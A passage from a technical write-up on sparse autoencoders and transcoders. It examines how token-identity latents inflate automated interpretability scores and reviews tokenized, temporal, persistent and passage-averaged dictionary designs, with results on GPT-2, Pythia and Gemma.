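| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.7% / 79.4% | 77.2% / 85.7% | 0.34 / 0.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 75.8% / 79.6% | 80.5% / 84.6% | 0.35 / 0.44 |

The detection and fuzzing averages cover about 500 latents, so those differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The simulation averages cover only 50. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the margin of error on a difference would be about 0.10, so the result for Gemma is uncertain.

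Transcoders could have more token-identity latents than the autoencoders here because a transcoder's encoder takes in the residual stream, which includes the token's embedding. The autoencoders take in the MLP's output, which doesn't necessarily include it. Paulo and colleagues also found that explanations of transcoder latents stayed more accurate at weak activations and led to fewer false positives. A latent for the token "papers" would have both properties, but so would a contextual latent with a precise explanation.

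Suppose token-identity latents score 25 percentage points higher on average than other latents, and each group's mean score is the same in both kinds of dictionary. By the inflation formula, the share of token-identity latents would then have to be 43 points higher in the skip transcoder to explain its whole detection advantage on Pythia-160M, but only 15 points higher on Gemma-2-2B. If the gap in scores is 15 points, those figures rise to 71 for Pythia and 25 for Gemma. Token identity is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage on Pythia-160M, but it could explain the smaller one on Gemma. Classifying the 500 latents already scored would settle the question.

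The same check would be useful for *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which reports better interpretability from a dictionary that takes each token's activation from whichever layer matters most for the next prediction. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, those layers range from 3 to 11, while the single-layer dictionaries it is compared with use only layer 11. If token-identity latents are more common in the earlier layers, the *ScopeSAE* dictionary could have more of them for that reason alone.

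### A reporting template

The template below adds token dependence to the checklist from van der Ben and colleagues. The scores and prevalences for X and Y come from the illustrative reversed ranking. The margins are based on an assumed 1,000 latents and a standard deviation of 0.12 within each group. All other entries are invented to show the format.

| Field | Dictionary X | Dictionary Y |
|---|---|---|
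| Width and L0 | 16,384 latents, L0 of 50 | Same |
| Text and sampling | 10 million tokens of web text; 40 examples per latent from all activation levels | Same |
| Explainer and scorer | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for both | Same |
| Test | Detection, 50 active and 50 random passages | Same |
| Latents scored | 1,000, chosen at random from those with at least 90 activating passages | Same |
| Draws and stability | 5 draws, ICC 0.56 | 5 draws, ICC 0.54 |
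| Definition of token identity | Token explains at least 70% of variance on separate text; case and spacing variants merged; fragments included | Same |
| Prevalence | 40% ± 3 | 5% ± 1 |
| Prevalence with cut-offs of 50% and 90% | 46% and 31% | 8% and 3% |
| Average score, all latents | 0.80 ± 0.01 | 0.76 ± 0.01 |
| Average, token-identity latents | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.03 |
| Average, other latents | 0.70 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |
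| Inflation | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.010 ± 0.003 |
| Average at a shared prevalence of 20% | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Other latents, same-token negatives | 0.58; token baseline 0.52 | 0.66; token baseline 0.53 |
| Frequency-weighted average | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Average for a randomized model | 0.79 | 0.74 |

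## Training dictionaries that store token identity elsewhere

Separate averages show how much token-identity latents contribute to a score, but they leave those latents in the dictionary. Training the dictionary differently can remove much of the need for them. Dooms and Wilhelm's tokenized sparse autoencoder does this with a table that holds one vector for each vocabulary item. Some later designs encourage latents to stay active across neighbouring tokens, and others encode whole passages at a time.

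### How the table works

Whenever the current token is "papers", the dictionary adds the table's vector for "papers" to the reconstruction. The latents then only have to account for what the context adds, such as whether the papers concern a divorce or a research group. If $x_j$ is the activation at position $j$ and $t_j$ is the token there, then

$$f(x_j) = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x_j - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right),$$

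$$\hat{x}_j = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x_j) + b_{\text{dec}} + T_{t_j},$$

where $T_{t_j}$ is the table's vector for that token. The table vector doesn't count towards the sparsity limit. An ordinary dictionary uses up one of its few active latents each time it represents "papers" with a latent of its own, so the table is the cheaper place to store the word.

Dooms and Wilhelm start each table vector at 0.5 times the activation that the model produces when it reads the token alone, after the start-of-sequence marker. They scale down the encoder's starting weights to match, so that the table and the latents both contribute to the reconstruction from the beginning of training. After training, the table vectors contain about 0.6 of the lone-token activation in GPT-2's middle layers and 0.5 in its later ones. These figures don't measure how much of an activation is token identity, because they depend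 on the starting value.

The table also needs a higher learning rate of 0.01, up to 100 times the rate for the rest of the dictionary. This may be because its vectors are updated less often. With 30 of 12,288 latents active at each position, an average latent is updated at one position in 410. An average table vector is updated at one in 50,257, the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, so it gets about 120 times fewer updates.

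Training takes only 3 to 5 percent longer, but the token table can take up a lot of memory. A dictionary of 12,288 latents stores one encoder and one decoder vector per latent, or 24,576 vectors. GPT-2's table adds another 50,257, which triples the total. For a dictionary twice as wide, adding the table only doubles the total. With Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 items and a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the table would be nearly eight times as large as the dictionary. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest keeping vectors only for the most common tokens, though they had not tried it.

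### Results on GPT-2 and Pythia

Dooms and Wilhelm presented the method at a 2024 ICML workshop, with results from small models. At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, tokenized dictionaries matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25 percent fewer active latents. Across the layers they tested, tokenized dictionaries trained to the final quality of ordinary ones 6 to 10 times faster.

Replacing Pythia-1.4B's real activations with the dictionary's reconstructions raises the model's prediction loss. The table cut this increase from 7.6 to 4.5 percent at layer 12, from 8.1 to 5.5 percent at layer 16, and from 15.5 to 12.1 percent at layer 20. The relative improvement shrinks with depth, from 41 to 22 percent, as one would expect if context matters more in later layers. These dictionaries were not fully trained, because they were given only 70 million tokens.

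Fewer than 5 percent of the latents in the tokenized GPT-2 dictionaries activated strongly on any token presented alone. This is good evidence that the table replaces token-identity latents, but the figure may somewhat overstate the effect. Between 10 and 50 percent of the latents in layers 5 to 10 were dead, so they couldn't activate on any token. A latent that no longer has to reconstruct the whole token may also activate less strongly and fall below a fixed threshold.

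Dooms and Wilhelm also included tokenized dictionaries in their blind ratings of 20 latents per dictionary. They rated each latent's complexity, where 1 means a single token, and its consistency, from 1 for no visible pattern to 5 for a pattern without exceptions.

| Dictionary, layer 8 of GPT-2 Small | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| TopK with table | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| ReLU | 1.1 | 3.6 |
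| ReLU with table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| RES-JB (ReLU, trained by Bloom) | 2.5 | 4.1 |

They call these ratings preliminary. If ratings within a dictionary have a standard deviation of about 1.2, the difference between two averages of 20 ratings each has a margin of error of about 0.7. Both gains in complexity are well above that margin, and the gain in consistency for TopK is barely above it. The tokenized TopK dictionary's lead over RES-JB is too small to distinguish from chance.

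A mistake in the reconstruction experiment also complicates the ReLU comparison, because it left the tokenized ReLU dictionary's table at its starting values. If the raters saw latents from that same dictionary, a fixed table was enough to raise complexity from 1.1 to 2.9.

### What happens to the interpretability score

A tokenized dictionary can get a lower average score even if its latents are more informative. In the invented dictionary X, 40 percent of latents were token-identity latents that scored 0.95, and the rest scored 0.70, for an average of 0.80. Suppose a table makes the token-identity latents unnecessary, and training replaces them with contextual latents that score 0.75. The new latents are easier to explain than the existing contextual ones, but the average falls to 0.72.

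Dooms and Wilhelm did not publish automated scores, so the size of the real change is unknown. Their consistency ratings are the closest substitute, because automated scores also depend on how well a latent follows its description. Those ratings rose for TopK but not for ReLU. A randomized language model would be a useful test. If token identity accounts for most of the high scores that Heap and colleagues found for random models, adding a token lookup table should lower those scores much more than it lowers the trained model's.

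The scoring pipeline needs no changes, because the table affects only the reconstruction. But a report should describe the table as part of the dictionary, including how many vectors it has, how they were initialized, and whether training updated them. It should also mention that each position uses one table vector in addition to its active latents.

The average interpretability score should exclude the table vectors. By construction, "the current token is 'papers'" perfectly explains when the dictionary uses the "papers" vector. Averaging 50,257 perfect scores with 12,288 latent scores of 0.70 would give 0.94.

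### Shared meaning and word pairs

The table holds more than the identity of each token. Dooms and Wilhelm report that the median cosine similarity between a table vector and its closest match is 0.89, usually because the two tokens are variants such as "The" and "the". A commenter on their work pointed out that this affects how to trace a model's computation, because if the vectors for all numbers are nearly the same, a later component that responds to the vector for "9" may be using only the fact that the token is a number.

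The table can store anything that follows from the current token alone, including general properties that many tokens share. For example, the vector for each word that starts with S can encode that fact, so the dictionary may be less likely to learn a "starts with S" latent. The table could therefore remove some general latents along with the token-identity ones, much as absorption does.

However, token identity remains the easiest thing to read from the table. For activations from 128-token prompts, the most similar table vector belonged to the prompt's exact last token 88 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the layer. The match rate was only 35 to 77 percent with the lone-token activations that the table started from.

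Because the encoder still receives the full activation, it has to learn which part the table already covers. The same commenter suggested subtracting the table vector from the activation before encoding. Dooms and Wilhelm had earlier tried something similar. They removed single-token directions from the encoder and found that this made some contextual latents harder to interpret. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge normally activates on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" when the earlier words fit, but without the token directions such latents tended not to activate on those words. This suggests that good contextual latents may also need information about the current token.

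Another objection is that the table simply makes the dictionary bigger. Dooms and Wilhelm found that a tokenized dictionary with 6,144 latents reconstructed activations better than an ordinary one with 49,152. This comparison is close to fair once the table is counted toward the dictionary's size. However, the ordinary dictionary was still improving slightly faster when training stopped at 130 million tokens. They agreed that a longer run with matched sizes would be fairer, but did not report one.

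Latents for word pairs also remain. Dooms and Wilhelm categorized the first latents of the tokenized TopK dictionary at layer 8. Five respond to pairs, such as "shown that" or a number followed by "feet", and four respond to part of a word. Only one has an overall theme, film plots. The pair latents are contextual by definition, but many are nearly as easy to explain as a latent for "papers". A table for common pairs would be the natural extension, which Dooms and Wilhelm leave to future work.

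Masking disrupts such frequent combinations without using a table. In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replace 30 percent of the input tokens with "..." while training Matryoshka dictionaries. With 20 active latents per token, the absorption score, where higher is better, rose from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma-2-2B. With 80 or 160 active latents, the score fell slightly on Gemma. Masking may do little about token-identity latents, because it makes the context less reliable but leaves every unmasked token fully visible. Narayanaswamy and colleagues leave automated interpretability scores to later work.

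### Latents that stay active across tokens

A topic usually lasts for many tokens, while the current token changes at almost every position. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to separate context from token identity. It reserves 20 percent of the latents for high-level information and trains them to reconstruct as much of the activation as they can on their own. The other 80 percent reconstruct the remainder.

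An additional loss term makes the high-level latents' activations similar at neighbouring positions and different between unrelated texts. If $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are the high-level activations at a token and the one before it, and $s$ is cosine similarity, one half of the term is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(z_i,\,z'_i)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s(z_i,\,z'_k)}},$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs in the batch. The other half swaps the roles of $z$ and $z'$. A "papers" latent does badly on this term because the word before "papers" is almost never "papers". A latent for academic publishing can be active on both words. The remaining 80 percent of latents have no such constraint and can still represent single tokens.

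Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let each latent learn how long to remember. Latent $i$ has a state $h_i$, which combines its previous state with its new activation $a_i$:

$$h_i^{(j)} = \lambda_i\,h_i^{(j-1)} + (1-\lambda_i)\,a_i^{(j)} .$$

A state with $\lambda_i$ near 0 follows the current token, while one with $\lambda_i = 0.99$ keeps about 37 percent of its strength after 100 tokens without new activation. The decoder uses the states, so training gives a latent a high $\lambda_i$ if carrying its state forward helps reconstruct later activations.

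Both groups report automated interpretability scores for layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Bhalla and colleagues used the *SAEBench* test, while Luo and colleagues followed Bills and colleagues' procedure, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Dictionary | Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues | Gemma, Bhalla and colleagues | Pythia, Luo and colleagues | Gemma, Luo and colleagues |
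|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Matryoshka | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Temporal | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Persistent, all latents | – | – | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Persistent, fastest 50% | – | – | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Persistent, slowest 1% | – | – | 0.84 | 0.79 |

On Pythia, the temporal dictionary scores 0.04 below BatchTopK in both tests. Yet simple classifiers identified a question's subject, and which question a token came from, much better with its latents than with the ordinary dictionaries' latents. This pattern is what we would expect if token-identity latents get higher scores, although neither group measured how many of these latents each dictionary had. On Gemma, the scores differ little or not at all.

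The persistent dictionary gives a more direct estimate of the advantage of local patterns. Its fast latents often respond to letters, substrings or grammatical patterns. If the overall average represents all latents equally, the slower half must average about 0.79 on Pythia and 0.81 on Gemma, so the fast half raises the overall score by 0.07 and 0.04 respectively. Not every fast latent is a token-identity latent, but few other published figures quantify this advantage.

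Part of that advantage comes from the test, which scored each latent's new activation $a_i$, not the state $h_i$ that accumulates the context. Slow latents receive relatively many of their activations at punctuation and conjunctions, and a scorer that knows only the topic may have trouble predicting activity on a particular comma. In Luo and colleagues' results, the states of the slowest latents, as a group, predicted the current subject nearly as well as latents chosen using subject labels, so a low score here doesn't mean that a latent carries little information.

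In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) split the activation itself into a part that the earlier context predicts and a part that is new at the current position. Much of a token's identity should end up in the new part, except where the context makes the word easy to guess. Luo and colleagues put the method's attention module at about a billion parameters, compared with the roughly 16,000 that their persistent dictionary adds.

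### Encoding whole passages

Averaging activations over a passage before encoding them weakens the signal from any single word. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, train a dictionary on the average activation over one turn of a conversation with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They then compare descriptions of its active latents with those from an ordinary dictionary, and the better dictionary depends on the test:

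- In a matching test, a judge model had to pick the right text out of ten from the descriptions alone. It succeeded 95.0 percent of the time with the ordinary dictionary's most strongly active latents and 73.9 percent with the turn-averaged ones.
- In a coverage test, the judge chose which of two lists better described a text's content, form, tone and purpose. The turn-averaged list beat that same ordinary list 79.7 percent of the time.

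A distinctive word makes a text easy to recognize, so token-identity latents help with matching even when they convey little about the text as a whole. They also score well on detection with random negatives, for a similar reason.

Der and colleagues also tried keeping both kinds of information by training one dictionary on the turn's average and another on each token's difference from that average. This resembles the tokenized design, except that the second dictionary has to learn its latents for token detail. With 128 active latents in total, the pair's error was 21.2 percent of the activations' squared length, compared with 16.2 percent for the ordinary dictionary and 16.7 percent for a single nested dictionary that learned both tasks.

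*Beyond Token Scale* compares chunk averaging with temporal training on the same model. Only 16.8 percent of the temporal dictionary's latents passed the paper's test for high-level concepts, compared with 17.2 percent for BatchTopK and about twice that share for the dictionary trained on chunk averages. This is consistent with the better classification results of Bhalla and colleagues, because the census samples the whole dictionary and the stability loss applies to only a fifth of it.

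The interpretability scores in *Beyond Token Scale* are not comparable with the usual ones. The paper prompts the explainer to look for a topic, style, intent or similar pattern, and not for a trigger token. An explainer that follows these instructions can't describe a "papers" latent as "the word 'papers'". The prompt therefore probably lowers the scores of token-identity latents, but it doesn't remove them from the dictionary.
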